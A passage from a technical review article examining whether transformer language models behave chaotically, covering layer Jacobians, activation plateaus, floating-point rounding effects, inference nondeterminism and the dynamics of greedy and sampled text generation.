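|δ + Jδ|² = |δ|² + |Jδ|² + 2 δ·Jδ

The last term can be negative. If a block turns a difference δ into −1.5δ, the block's norm is at least 1.5, but adding its output to the stream leaves −0.5δ, which is half as long as δ. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found that adjacent layers systematically counteracted each other's contributions to the stream in 5 of 7 major open models.

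Jaca and colleagues say chaos requires both stretching and folding. They attribute the stretching to attention and the feed-forward block, and the folding to normalisation. However, stretching followed by normalisation is not enough for chaos. Suppose a repeated layer doubles the first coordinate of a two-number vector, leaves the second unchanged, and rescales the vector to length 1. At first, the angle between two nearby vectors close to the second axis almost doubles at each step. But every vector that does not start exactly on the second axis eventually settles along the first, in one direction or the other.

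The fold in the tent map sends distant points to the same point. Normalisation does this only to vectors that point in the same direction and differ in length. If trained layers also fold together vectors that point in different directions, the attention and feed-forward blocks must be the cause.

### A product can be much smaller than its factors

Norms above 1 in every part do not establish exponential growth through the whole network. Take two matrices that act on a difference (x, y):

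A: (x, y) → (0.1x + 3y, 0.1y)

B: (x, y) → (0.1x, 3x + 0.1y)

Each has a norm of about 3, so multiplying the norms suggests that any two such layers can stretch a difference ninefold. The table tracks the difference (0, 1).

| Layers | After one layer | After two layers | Final length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then A | (3, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.01) | 0.6 |
| A, then B | (3, 0.1) | (0.3, 9.01) | 9.0 |

A moves the difference into the first coordinate. Applying A again shrinks it, but applying B stretches it. If A repeats forever, the Lyapunov exponent is ln 0.1, or −2.3 per layer. If A and B alternate, it is about +1.1. Both matrices have the same norm and the same eigenvalues (0.1, twice), so the norms and eigenvalues of individual layers don't determine what a stack of layers does. A and B are non-normal, meaning they lack a full set of eigenvectors at right angles to each other.

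In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) measured how far the directions that one layer stretches most overlap with those that the next layer stretches most. They computed exact Jacobians for Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B at the last token of each of 1,000 Wikipedia passages. For each pair of neighbouring layers, they compared the 64 output directions in which the earlier layer stretches most with the 64 input directions to which the later layer responds most. The overlap is 1 if the two sets span the same space and about 0.016 for random directions in a stream of 4,096 numbers. It averaged 0.016 in Llama and 0.032 in OLMo. The differences that one layer stretches most are therefore mostly not the ones that the next layer stretches most, and multiplying the norms of the layers' Jacobians would greatly overstate how much differences grow.

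Fernando and Guitchounts passed each token's vector through a layer without the preceding text, so attention had only one vector to average, and its weight was always 1. Their Jacobians therefore leave out changes in attention weights, which Jaca and colleagues consider the source of attention's nonlinear amplification.

Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, studied a different kind of alignment. They left out the residual connection and tested whether different layers stretch the same input directions into the same output directions. They found that this alignment correlated with benchmark performance across more than 30 models. The two results are compatible, because A is perfectly aligned with itself in this sense even though applying it twice shrinks every difference.

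### Growth, a plateau and contraction

To test all the parts together, Jaca and colleagues made small changes to the embedding of a single token and measured the length of the resulting difference after each layer. It grew rapidly in the first few layers, stayed roughly constant in the middle layers, and shrank in the last layers. In the middle layers, the length was proportional to r^0.993 (± 0.007 in the exponent), where r is the size of the original change. The exponent is close to 1, as expected if the Jacobians describe the response, so doubling the change nearly doubles the difference.

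The 0.993 is not a Lyapunov exponent. A layer that halves every difference also gives an exponent of 1. But the result rules out one explanation of the plateau, namely that the difference had filled the available range, as happens in the doubling map. The height of the plateau would then not depend on r. It did, so the growth stopped while the difference was still small. (Below a certain size, rounding errors hide this proportionality.)

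A single exponent per layer describes such a profile badly. The following numbers are invented, but they have the measured shape.

| Layers | Growth factor | Rate per layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 20 | 0.75 |
| 5–24 | 1 | 0 |
| 25–28 | 0.5 | −0.17 |
| All 28 | 10 | 0.08 |

The average rate of 0.08 gives the correct total growth, but differences don't grow at that rate in any part of the network. Stopping four layers earlier would raise the average to 0.12. In Hunt and Ott's straight-line test, the logarithm of the growth would rise, level off and then fall. The level section is straight, but its slope is about zero. Differences could grow at a steady positive rate in the first few layers, but there are too few of those layers to establish that.

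### Quasi-Lyapunov exponents

Li, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models*, make a stronger claim, that large language models are chaotic systems. They define a "quasi-Lyapunov exponent" between layers m and n:

λ = lim (δₘ → 0) 1/(n − m) · ln( |δₙ| / |δₘ| )

Here δₘ is a small change at layer m and δₙ is the resulting difference at layer n. Li and colleagues adapt the classical definition because a language model's layers differ from each other and are limited in number. The quantity is a finite-time exponent for one particular difference. They treat a positive value as the sensitivity to initial conditions found in chaotic systems.

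Li and colleagues used a 40-layer Qwen model that represents each token with 5,120 numbers. With the input "Cats are animals", they changed one number in one token's vector, either by 0.01 or by 1 per cent of its value, at layers 10, 20, 30 and 39. They labelled each number in the next output divergent if it changed by more than the original number had, and convergent otherwise. Shallow layers were mostly convergent, while deeper layers showed pronounced divergence, which they interpret as chaotic regions.

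Comparing single numbers makes these labels hard to interpret. Suppose a layer spreads a change of length 1 evenly over all 5,120 numbers of a vector, keeping the length of the change at 1. Each number then changes by 1/√5120, or about 0.014, so all of them are labeled convergent, with an exponent of −4.3, even though the total change has not shrunk. The "divergent" label is more informative, because the total change is at least as large as the change in any one number. But it describes only a single step for a few chosen changes to one short sentence.

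In another experiment, Li and colleagues set the smallest 5 per cent of activations, by absolute value, to zero in every layer. Accuracy on 11,528 Chinese multiple-choice questions fell by more than 20 per cent. They treat this as sensitivity to initial conditions, which concerns how two starting states evolve under the same undisturbed rule. But the experiment disturbs the computation again at every layer, so it measures how well the model tolerates repeated damage.

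Li and colleagues report divergence in the deep layers, while Jaca and colleagues report contraction at the end of the network. They studied different models, but both results can hold even in the same model, because Li and colleagues introduced a new change at each layer they tested, while Jaca and colleagues followed a change from the input. A late layer can stretch some new differences and shrink the ones that arrive from earlier layers, as with A and B. This would also explain why Jaca and colleagues found both large norms in the late feed-forward blocks and contraction in the late layers of the same model.

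Li and colleagues also found that the length of a token's vector in their model grew by a factor of about 1.32 per layer in the first ten layers and about 1.08 per layer in most of the rest, a roughly hundredfold increase over the whole network. As in ReLU networks, a difference can then grow in absolute terms while shrinking relative to the vector. The relative difference is often more important for the next block, because normalisation divides by the vector's size.

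### Directions in the residual stream

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) also multiplied the Jacobians of all layers together. They summarised the product by its effective rank, which is 1 if the product carries differences in a single direction and k if it carries them equally in k directions. In Llama, the effective rank was 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for all 32 layers. In Gemma, it was 5.9 for the full network. In OLMo, it was about 42, compared with about 326 before training.

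These numbers measure how unevenly the network stretches different directions, not whether differences grow. Suppose a network stretches seven of 4,096 directions by the same factor and flattens the rest. A difference in a random direction typically has about 4 per cent of its length in those seven, so its stretch factor is about 24 times smaller than the largest. Over 32 layers, an exponent based on the largest stretch would exceed one based on random changes by about 0.1 per layer, which could be enough to give the two exponents opposite signs.

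Fernando and Guitchounts then removed the non-normal part of every Jacobian without changing the Jacobian's eigenvalues. The effective rank in Llama rose from 7.1 to 45.4 (the 7.1 comes from a slightly different calculation than the one that gave 6.7), and the overall size of the product fell by several orders of magnitude. Much of the amplification therefore comes from the non-normal part, which cannot be seen in the eigenvalues.

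They also report that about 98 per cent of the eigenvalues are complex, which means that layers rotate differences as well as stretching them. But in a matrix of the same size filled with independent random numbers from a bell curve, almost 99 per cent of the eigenvalues are complex on average, so the high percentage is not by itself a sign of learned rotation, let alone of chaos.

In an earlier study, *Transformer Dynamics* (2025), Fernando and Guitchounts tested large displacements of the residual stream in Llama 3.1 8B. They plotted the stream in the plane of the two directions in which it varies most, moved the state to other points in this plane at different layers, and let the pass continue. States moved in early layers were drawn back towards their original position, while those moved in later layers travelled in other directions in an orderly way. They describe the early pull as "attractor-like"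 and the result as preliminary.

The longer version of *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) adds that states displaced at the first layer often ended far from the undisturbed path, while those displaced in the middle layers ended closer to it. An initial pull back toward the path therefore doesn't guarantee a return. States displaced later also have fewer layers in which to drift away. A strict attractor would have to hold nearby states indefinitely, and a pass that stops after 32 layers can't test that.

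### Plateaus and sudden jumps

Research on "activation plateaus" measures the effect of a change as it grows from small to large. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated the last token's residual stream vector near the beginning of GPT-2 small, keeping its length fixed. They compared the original and new next-token predictions using KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. When they started from an artificial random vector instead of a real one, the predictions changed immediately.

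In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took pairs of prompts that differed only in the last word, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "in". They moved in small steps from one prompt's last-token vector after the first layer to the other's, and measured the Euclidean distance between the outputs after the last layer. For dissimilar pairs like this one, the output barely changed, then jumped, then barely changed again. For similar pairs, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed at a fairly even rate.

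Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts stable regions. They tested Qwen2 and OLMo models on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts and found hardly any jumps in untrained models. The jumps became sharper with training and with model size.

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) found in *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge* that the jump also becomes sharper from layer to layer in GPT-2 Large. To locate the cause, they held the output of either the attention blocks or the feed-forward blocks constant while they blended two vectors. The plateaus disappeared when they fixed the feed-forward output but changed little when they fixed the attention output. The Jacobians of the feed-forward blocks were largest at the jump. A version of the model without normalisation had almost the same plateaus, so normalisation does not seem to be necessary for this kind of damping, although that version was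 originally trained with normalisation, which may have influenced its weights.

In the most recent study, *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They rotated vectors at an early layer and recorded the angle at which the resulting difference at the second-to-last layer passed a threshold. Some rotations were towards directions that probably represent a concept, for example the average difference between sentence pairs such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". Others were towards mixtures of two such directions. The angle was somewhat larger for mixtures. For two equally sensitive directions, the typical result means that the sine of the angle is about 5 per cent larger for an even mixture than for either direction alone. Random directions showed almost no such effect.

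Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret this as error correction. If a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions, the concepts interfere slightly, and later layers have to suppress the interference without losing the concepts. They also mention other explanations, including broad basins of attraction.

Plateaus can be consistent with the fast early growth that Jaca and colleagues measured, because the experiments work at very different scales. They used changes of about 0.0004 in the embeddings and found a proportional response, whereas a rotation of 40 degrees changes a vector by about two thirds of its length. Inside a plateau, the response can still be proportional to the change, as long as the response is small compared with the jump at the edge.

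None of these plateau studies reports chaos, and their results resemble those of the toy classifier with one tanh neuron per layer, which stretches differences only near the boundary between its classes. If the layers acted like a chaotic map, a path between two inputs would cross more and more jumps as layers were added, like the multiplying teeth of the tent map. Janiak and colleagues typically found a single jump, and in GPT-2 Large extra layers made it sharper. But they sampled 50 points along each path, so they could have missed much finer structure near the boundary.

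## What does finite precision change?

A computer stores every number in a fixed number of bits, so a program with a fixed amount of memory has only finitely many states. If it keeps applying the same deterministic rule, it must eventually return to an earlier state and then repeat the same cycle. *Computing Economic Chaos* (2022) states the classical objection that follows from this, which is that every computed orbit is a cycle or runs into one, even if the true orbits of the map are chaotic. Strictly speaking, then, no orbit computed on a digital computer is chaotic, including one computed by a neural network.

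### The doubling map on a computer

The doubling map is an extreme case. Each step removes one binary digit, so a fraction with 53 binary digits reaches exactly 0 within 53 steps and stays there.

Float64, the double-precision format common in scientific computing, keeps 53 significant binary digits. Its closest value to 0.8 is about 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ too large. The true orbit of 0.8 cycles through four values forever, but the error in the computed orbit doubles at every step and reaches 0.2 at step 52. The true orbit is then back at 0.8, so the computed value is 1, which the map turns into 0.

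None of these 52 steps involves rounding, because doubling a binary number and subtracting 1 are both exact. Ah-Weng and Coveney (2026), in *On the Statistical Reliability of Chaotic Simulations at Reduced Precision*, use this map to show that long-run behaviour can be wrong even when every step is exact. They tested formats with 1 to 24 significant binary digits, the last of which matches float32 (single precision). Very small starting values take longer to reach 0, since these formats go down to 2⁻¹⁴⁹. After 149 steps, every starting value in every format had reached 0.

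Other chaotic maps lose their states more slowly. Ah-Weng and Coveney applied the logistic map, x → 4x(1 − x), repeatedly to all 1,065,353,217 float32 numbers from 0 to 1, and after 100 steps fewer than a million distinct values remained. Nearby orbits of this map separate in exact arithmetic, but on a computer two orbits that come close enough can round to the same number and stay identical from then on.

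### Long cycles, shadows and ideal maps

Cycles are often too long to notice. Corless (2025), in *Numerical Methods for Chaotic ODE*, writes that the longest cycle grows with the square root of the number of floating-point numbers. Between 0 and 1, that would mean cycles on the order of 30,000 steps in float32 and 2 billion in float64. At low precision, cycles can be very short. In an example from *Periodicity of chaotic trajectories in realizations of finite computer precisions*, the logistic map, computed with rounded decimals, entered a 103-step cycle after 15 steps.

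Long before a computed orbit repeats, it stops following the true orbit from the same starting point. Hammel, Yorke and Grebogi (1987), in *Do numerical orbits of chaotic dynamical processes represent true orbits?*, consider a calculation with 50-bit accuracy in which errors double at every step, so after about 50 steps the errors are as large as the values being computed. But the computed orbit may still stay close to the true orbit from a slightly different starting point, which is called its "shadow". *Revisiting Hammel et al. (1987)* (2016) restates their theorem for the logistic map with a factor of 3.8 instead of 4. The theorem guarantees a shadow within 10⁻⁸ for ten million steps.

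Grebogi, Hammel and colleagues (1990) later developed a rigorous procedure for testing whether a noisy orbit has such shadows. According to *Efficient method for detection of periodic orbits in chaotic maps and flows* (2007), a chaotic system can lack long shadows if the number of directions in which it amplifies differences keeps changing.

A shadow may also be an atypical orbit. Corless proved that every computed orbit of the Gauss map, which takes x to the fractional part of 1/x, has a shadow for all time that starts at most four rounding errors away. Yet every computed orbit is eventually periodic, whereas almost all true orbits never repeat. The doubling map has the same problem even though its arithmetic is exact. Its computed orbits are true orbits, but they all start from fractions whose orbits end at 0, and the orbit of a number picked at random from the interval almost never reaches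 0.

Another reply is that chaos is a property of the ideal map, which the program only approximates. Corless solved Lorenz's equations twice with slightly different error tolerances. At time 50 the two solutions did not agree in a single digit, but their plots looked the same. Many long-run averages also agree in such cases, and Corless calls it an open problem why they are usually right. Ah-Weng and Coveney found an exception in the logistic map computed in float32. They started from evenly spread values, and the distribution of computed states was most accurate when averaged over 95 steps. When averaged over unlimited time, its error was about 200 times the error at 95 steps.

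This last reply fits networks less well than it fits physics. A weather program rounds its numbers, but it approximates an atmosphere in which no rounding occurs. The weights of a language model also define an ideal function on the real numbers, but people use the rounded program, and there is no system outside the computer that it approximates.

### A forward pass ends before any cycle

The objection from cycles hardly matters for a single forward pass, because a 32-layer network, for example, stops after 32 steps. Its layers also differ, so even a repeated state would not have to start a cycle.

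The number of possible states is also enormous. A single token's vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each has 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible bit patterns, and a text has many tokens. With only one number per layer, by contrast, the doubling map would take every bfloat16 number between ½ and 1 to exactly 0 within 8 steps, because bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, keeps only 8 significant binary digits. Ah-Weng and Coveney suggest that the much larger state spaces of high-dimensional systems help explain why low precision often works well in climate and weather models.

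### The smallest difference and new differences

Finite precision limits how small a difference can be in a forward pass. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 1/128 apart. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 1.00012, which becomes exactly 1 in bfloat16. Two inputs that differ by less than this spacing may therefore become the same input. The definition of sensitive dependence cannot be applied below that scale because it requires two distinct inputs.

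Rounding also creates differences that were not in the input. Wong, Sun and Sinha (2026), in *Induced Numerical Instability*, separate this from the sensitivity of the function itself. Let f(x) be the exact output and ŷ the result after rounding both the input and the output. Let ε be the largest relative rounding error and L the largest factor by which f stretches a difference. Then

‖ŷ − f(x)‖ ≤ L·ε·‖x‖ + ε·‖f(x)‖ + terms of order ε²

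The first term is the input's rounding error after f has amplified it, and the second is the rounding error in the result. More digits make ε smaller but leave L unchanged. Wong and colleagues describe a small tanh network that multiplies a tiny change in one input by about 8, and it would do so in any number format.

How much a rounding error grows depends on the network's depth. Suppose a forward pass amplifies differences tenfold over 32 layers, so that λ = ln(10)/32 ≈ 0.072 per layer. By the formula from the section on finite-time exponents, a relative rounding error δ would need ln(Δ/δ)/λ such layers to reach order one (Δ = 1).

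| Format | Significant binary digits | Largest relative rounding error | Error after 32 layers | Layers needed to reach order one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 8 | 0.0039 | 0.039 | 77 |
| float16 | 11 | 0.00049 | 0.0049 | 106 |
| float32 | 24 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 231 |
| float64 | 53 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 510 |

The table shows how a single error at the input grows, but every layer rounds again. If each layer adds an error of the same relative size in an independent direction, the total after 32 layers is about 27 times one rounding error instead of 10 times. In bfloat16 that is about 11 per cent of the vector's length. In every format, the total would reach order one about 14 layers earlier than in the table. Real programs differ from this model because they round many times per layer and often add up long sums in a more precise format.

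Going from bfloat16 to float32 makes rounding errors 65,536 times smaller. In a chaotic loop that doubles differences at every step, the errors then reach any given size only 16 steps later than they would in bfloat16. A forward pass ends after its last layer, so its final error stays about 65,536 times smaller.

### Plateaus and jumps in float32

Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, measured what rounding does inside two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They changed the input embeddings by tiny amounts and recorded the change in the final hidden vector, from which the model computes the scores of the next token. Dividing the size of the output change by the size of the input change gives a slope. Islam and colleagues describe three regimes:

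- In the constant regime, the change is so small that rounding removes it, and the output stays the same down to the last bit.
- In the chaotic regime, the change survives, but rounding errors determine what happens to the output.
- In the signal-dominated regime, the change is large enough to outweigh the rounding errors.

The direction of the change mattered only in the last regime. At a size of 0.1, the directions that the Jacobian stretches most also produced the largest effects. At 10⁻¹⁰, all directions behaved much alike, including a random one. This makes sense because float32 can't represent most of such a small change. Float32 numbers near 0.01, for example, are about 10⁻⁹ apart. The input then changes only in a few last digits, and this change need not point in the intended direction.

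Islam and colleagues also moved the embedding in many minute steps and calculated the slope for each step. They used 100 prompts per dataset for Llama and 10 for GPT-OSS, with one dataset of general questions and one of harmful requests. The median slope was 0 in all four combinations, but the mean ranged from 2.6 × 10⁵ to 8.8 × 10⁶. Most steps changed nothing, and a few made the output jump. (These plateaus are unrelated to the activation plateaus in GPT-2, which can extend over tens of degrees of rotation.)

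The slopes are huge partly because the steps are so small. A jump of 0.0003 over a step of 10⁻¹⁰ gives a slope of 3 million. The output jumps back and forth within a small range. If it kept changing at that rate, moving the embedding by 0.001 would change the output by 3,000. The largest distance the output moved from its starting point ranged from 0.0001 for Llama on harmful requests to 0.015 for Llama on general questions.

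A further experiment supports this reading. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the Jacobian of Llama stretches differences by a factor of at most 615, but a single measurement in the direction of greatest stretch gave more than 900. Islam and colleagues then added random noise of about 10⁻⁹ to the input and averaged over several passes. The estimate fell to about 600 with 10 passes and stayed close to that with 100 or more. The excess therefore comes from rounding, and without rounding the function has an ordinary slope. Even 615 may overstate the relative growth, because the final vector can be much longer than the embedding.

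The jumps can change which token scores highest when the two leading tokens are almost tied. In the main measurements, the scores (logits) of these two tokens were on average 0.54 to 0.98 apart, and the jumps hardly affected this gap. Islam and colleagues therefore constructed an embedding at which the two scores were almost equal. They tested a square grid of points on planes through this embedding, going up to 10⁻⁸ from it in each of two directions, in steps of 10⁻¹⁰. Between 15 and 16 per cent of pairs of neighbouring points had different top tokens. The regions with the same top token formed 779 to 866 separate pieces, depending on the plane.

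Islam and colleagues call this pattern fractal, but it has no detail finer than the plateaus, which averaged about 10⁻¹⁰ in width. In exact arithmetic, a single, almost straight boundary should cross such a small square. When the researchers repeated the slope measurements, the regimes appeared at larger scales in bfloat16 and at smaller scales in float64, as expected if rounding produces them.

In this study, "chaotic" therefore means that rounding errors dominate, not that orbits keep separating while staying in a bounded region. The study provides evidence that a change in the last digit can grow as it passes through the layers, and that whether it spreads or disappears is often decided early. Islam and colleagues also link such errors to failure rates of 23 to 31 per cent in systems of several cooperating models, but they did not test any such system.

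### Why the same prompt can give different answers

Such differences can arise even when the embeddings are identical, because the result of floating-point addition can depend on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ is 0, because rounding removes the 0.1 when it is added to the much larger number, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) is 0.1. A forward pass adds up thousands of products for every entry of a vector.

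Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) identifies batch size as the main reason a language model's answers vary between runs. A server processes several users' requests together, and the routines on its graphics processor (GPU) split up their sums differently depending on how many requests there are. The server always computes the same outputs for the same set of requests, but the variation seems random to a user who cannot see the other requests. For forward passes, the article rejects the common explanation, which Yuan and colleagues also give, that the parallel parts of a GPU finish in an unpredictable order. Multiplying the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times gave identical results.

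In dynamical-systems terms, changing the batch size slightly alters the rule but not the starting state. Most definitions of chaos compare two starting states under one rule. Corless instead uses a definition in which two copies of a system start from the same state and each continually receives its own small disturbances. If the system is chaotic, the copies separate after a time proportional to ln(1/ε), where ε is the size of the disturbances. Corless argues that this definition is equivalent to the usual one. In a loop, then, it makes little difference whether a small change affects the starting state or the rule.

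The effects on generated text can be large even with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a model with 235 billion parameters, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab used routines that always add in the same order, whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, such routines took 42 seconds instead of 26.

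Yuan and colleagues also varied the hardware, running four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in 12 configurations that combined two GPU types, two GPU counts (two or four) and three batch sizes. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, more than 90 per cent of the answers to a set of maths problems diverged at some point in bfloat16, compared with 2.2 per cent in float32. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, the standard deviation of its accuracy across configurations was 9 percentage points in bfloat16 and zero in float32. That test has only 30 problems, so a single answer changes the accuracy by more than 3 points. The length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens.

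In one of their examples, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent in one run, but in another run "have" led by 46.65 to 46.64. The two logits therefore differed by almost exactly 0.125 in the first run and by almost nothing in the second. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers between 16 and 32 are exactly 0.125 apart. If the logits were in that range, a change in the last bit of one of them would explain the whole difference between the runs. A near-tie and a coarse number format would then be enough to change which word ranked first, without strong amplification through the layers.

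Yuan and colleagues propose storing the weights in 16 bits but calculating in float32. This reduced divergence to less than 3.4 per cent of answers and used 34 per cent less memory than float32 throughout. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents a method that gives identical results on different types of GPU by restricting all arithmetic to one standardised operation, which multiplies and adds with a single rounding. Fixing the order of additions for every batch size does not by itself achieve this.

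In all these cases, the probabilities from a single forward pass differ only slightly. The differences of thousands of tokens arise because each selected token becomes part of the input to the next pass, where the difference between "know" and "have" is no longer small.

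## Is ordinary text generation chaotic?

Text generation is a better candidate for chaos than a single forward pass because it has a step that repeats. After each pass, a procedure called the decoder selects the next token, which becomes part of the input to the next pass. The weights stay the same throughout, so nobody has to invent the next step. (Generation normally ends with a stop token, but one can forbid that token and continue.)

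*The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that the randomness in generated text comes from the decoder, not from the model. Greedy decoding makes no random draws, so it always produces the same text when the weights, prompt, settings and numerical environment are fixed. This makes it the natural place to look for deterministic chaos.

### The state is the text

The next token can depend on everything in the context, so the state is the whole text so far. If the context grows without limit, the state gets one token longer at every step and can never return to an earlier value. The system then has no periodic states, which Devaney's definition of chaos requires, so it doesn't meet the definition even if the model writes "the" forever. Output that never repeats need not be chaotic. The text "ab aab aaab aaaab …" never enters a cycle, but its continuation is easy to predict.

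Real models have a limited context. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with V possible tokens and a window of K tokens. Once the window is full, the model drops the oldest token whenever it adds a new one. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) calls this operation a shift map. The number of possible states is V + V² + … + Vᴷ, or about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ if V is 50,000 and K is 1,000.

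Greedy decoding sends each of these states to exactly one successor. Like any deterministic program with a fixed amount of memory, it must therefore end in a cycle, as *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) proves.

A toy example from Zekri and colleagues is small enough to work through by hand. They trained a small model on a sequence of 0s and 1s in which each token is 0 if the sum of the previous three is even and 1 if it is odd. Under this rule, the eight possible windows of three tokens form four cycles:

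- 000 stays 000.
- 111 stays 111.
- 010 and 101 alternate.
- 001 leads to 011, then 110, then 100, and back to 001.

A single changed token can have a lasting effect in a system that is not chaotic. Changing the last token of 000 to 1 changes everything the rule generates afterwards, but the system has eight states and four short cycles, so it is not chaotic.

For a full-sized model, the guaranteed cycle may come far too late to matter. If the next token were an arbitrary fixed function of the window, the first repeated state would typically appear after about 10²³⁴⁹ tokens, roughly the square root of the number of states. Repetitive loops in greedy text begin much sooner than a finite state space requires, so they must have another cause. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* nevertheless presents them as a direct consequence of the finite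 state space.

### Sampling gives a Markov chain

If the decoder samples the next token, the current text determines only the probabilities of the possible next texts. The process is then a Markov chain, and the concept of deterministic chaos does not directly apply. Two runs from the same prompt usually differ because they use different random numbers, and the definitions of chaos exclude such noise. Jones, who studies chaos in a different kind of loop, explicitly does not claim that ordinary sampled generation is chaotic.

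Zekri and colleagues prove that the chain has a single stationary distribution, a set of long-run probabilities that does not depend on the prompt. Let ε be the smallest probability of going from one full window to another in K steps. After n steps, the chain's probabilities differ from the long-run ones by at most

(1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1)

In the toy model, the chain took about 300 steps to reach the stationary distribution at a temperature of 1 and about 30 at a temperature of 2. At 0.2, it had still not reached it after a million steps. The bound has little practical value for a full-sized model. Even if every token always had a probability of at least one in a million, ε could be as small as 10⁻⁶⁰⁰⁰ for a window of 1,000 tokens.

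Choosing all the random numbers in advance makes sampling deterministic. If both runs use the same numbers, any difference between them must come from their starting texts, although the rule for choosing the next token changes from step to step.

### When are two texts close?

Sensitive dependence is defined by comparing states that are arbitrarily close, but two different texts can't be arbitrarily close. If distance is the number of tokens that differ, the smallest possible distance between different texts is 1, so every text has a neighbourhood that contains only itself. A small distance can also be a large change in meaning, as when someone deletes the word "not".

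The doubling map also shifts a string of symbols, but its starting point has infinitely many binary digits. Two starting points can agree in the first million digits and differ afterwards, and each step moves the difference one digit closer to the front. A 1,000-token prompt from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens contains at most about 15,600 bits, and the model can read all of them at the first step, so there are no further digits that could separate two runs later.

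One can make arbitrarily small changes to a prompt by changing its embeddings instead of its words. Most of the resulting vectors do not correspond to any text, but the model can process them. For every n, one can divide all possible prompt embeddings into regions, so that all prompts in a region lead to the same first n tokens. As n increases, these regions may split into smaller ones. Generation would have a form of sensitive dependence if every region, however small, contained prompts whose continuations eventually differed. This form of sensitive dependence requires exact arithmetic and an unlimited number of steps.

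### Identical text, then a jump

Jaca and colleagues changed prompt embeddings by about 0.0004 and generated text from them with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, using greedy decoding. The prompts asked for long answers, such as a review of propulsion systems for interstellar travel. The researchers measured the distance between two runs' hidden states for the newest token at each step. They used several measures, mainly the angle between the two vectors.

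In about 90 per cent of the pairs, the two runs produced identical text at first. During this stage, the distance between their hidden states could shrink, which gives a negative finite-time exponent. Later, the runs selected different tokens, and the distance jumped and soon stopped growing.

Exponential curves generally fitted these distances poorly. Jaca and colleagues therefore also used the first-divergence time, the number of tokens generated before the two runs first differ. They treat it as an analogue of the Lyapunov time, so a shorter time counts as more chaotic. The separation looked more gradual when they compared sentence embeddings, vectors that represent the meaning of whole sentences. They attribute this to each embedding combining information from many tokens, so the gradual appearance is not evidence that the runs themselves separate gradually.

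Jaca and colleagues also looked for signs of chaos within single runs. They used recurrence plots, which mark every pair of steps at which the hidden states are close. A diagonal line of marks means that two stretches of the run resemble each other. In the last layer, they found many short diagonals of different lengths, as in plots of the chaotic Lorenz system. The first layer's plots looked more like noise, and answers written as lists sometimes produced regular stripes.

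Short diagonals are compatible with chaos, but human-written text also returns to the same phrases and topics, so passing it through the model would probably produce short diagonals too, even though the model's output would not be fed back as input.

The last analysis estimates a correlation dimension D, defined by C(ε) ∼ ε^D for small ε, where C(ε) is the share of pairs of states closer together than ε. States spread along a curve give 1, states spread over a surface give 2, and chaotic attractors often give a value between whole numbers. The first-layer states resembled random vectors, while the last-layer states lay close to a set with far fewer dimensions than the 1,536 available. Sampling at a temperature of 0.6 disrupted this pattern in the last layer. The estimated dimension depended on how Jaca and colleagues measured distance, so they treat it as a sign of structure and not as a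 precise fractal dimension.

### Does the difference grow from token to token?

Selecting a token removes every difference too small to change the choice. If the scores of the two leading tokens are 0.3 apart and the changed prompt shifts this gap by 0.01, both runs select the same token. Both then receive the same embedding as their next input.

The original change persists because the altered prompt stays in the context and influences every later token, but its effect does not build up from token to token as it would in a chaotic map. Later tokens do not alter the hidden states of earlier ones, so until the first different token, the two runs are equivalent to two single forward passes over the same text with slightly different prompts. After 500 tokens, the difference has still passed through at most 28 layers, whereas a sufficiently small difference in the doubling map would have doubled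 500 times.

Attention may amplify the difference more in a longer text. But if the norm of its Jacobian grows as the square root of the number of tokens N, as Jaca and colleagues found, the product of 28 such norms grows only like N¹⁴. That is slower than any exponential, so on this estimate the growth rate per token would approach zero as the text gets longer.

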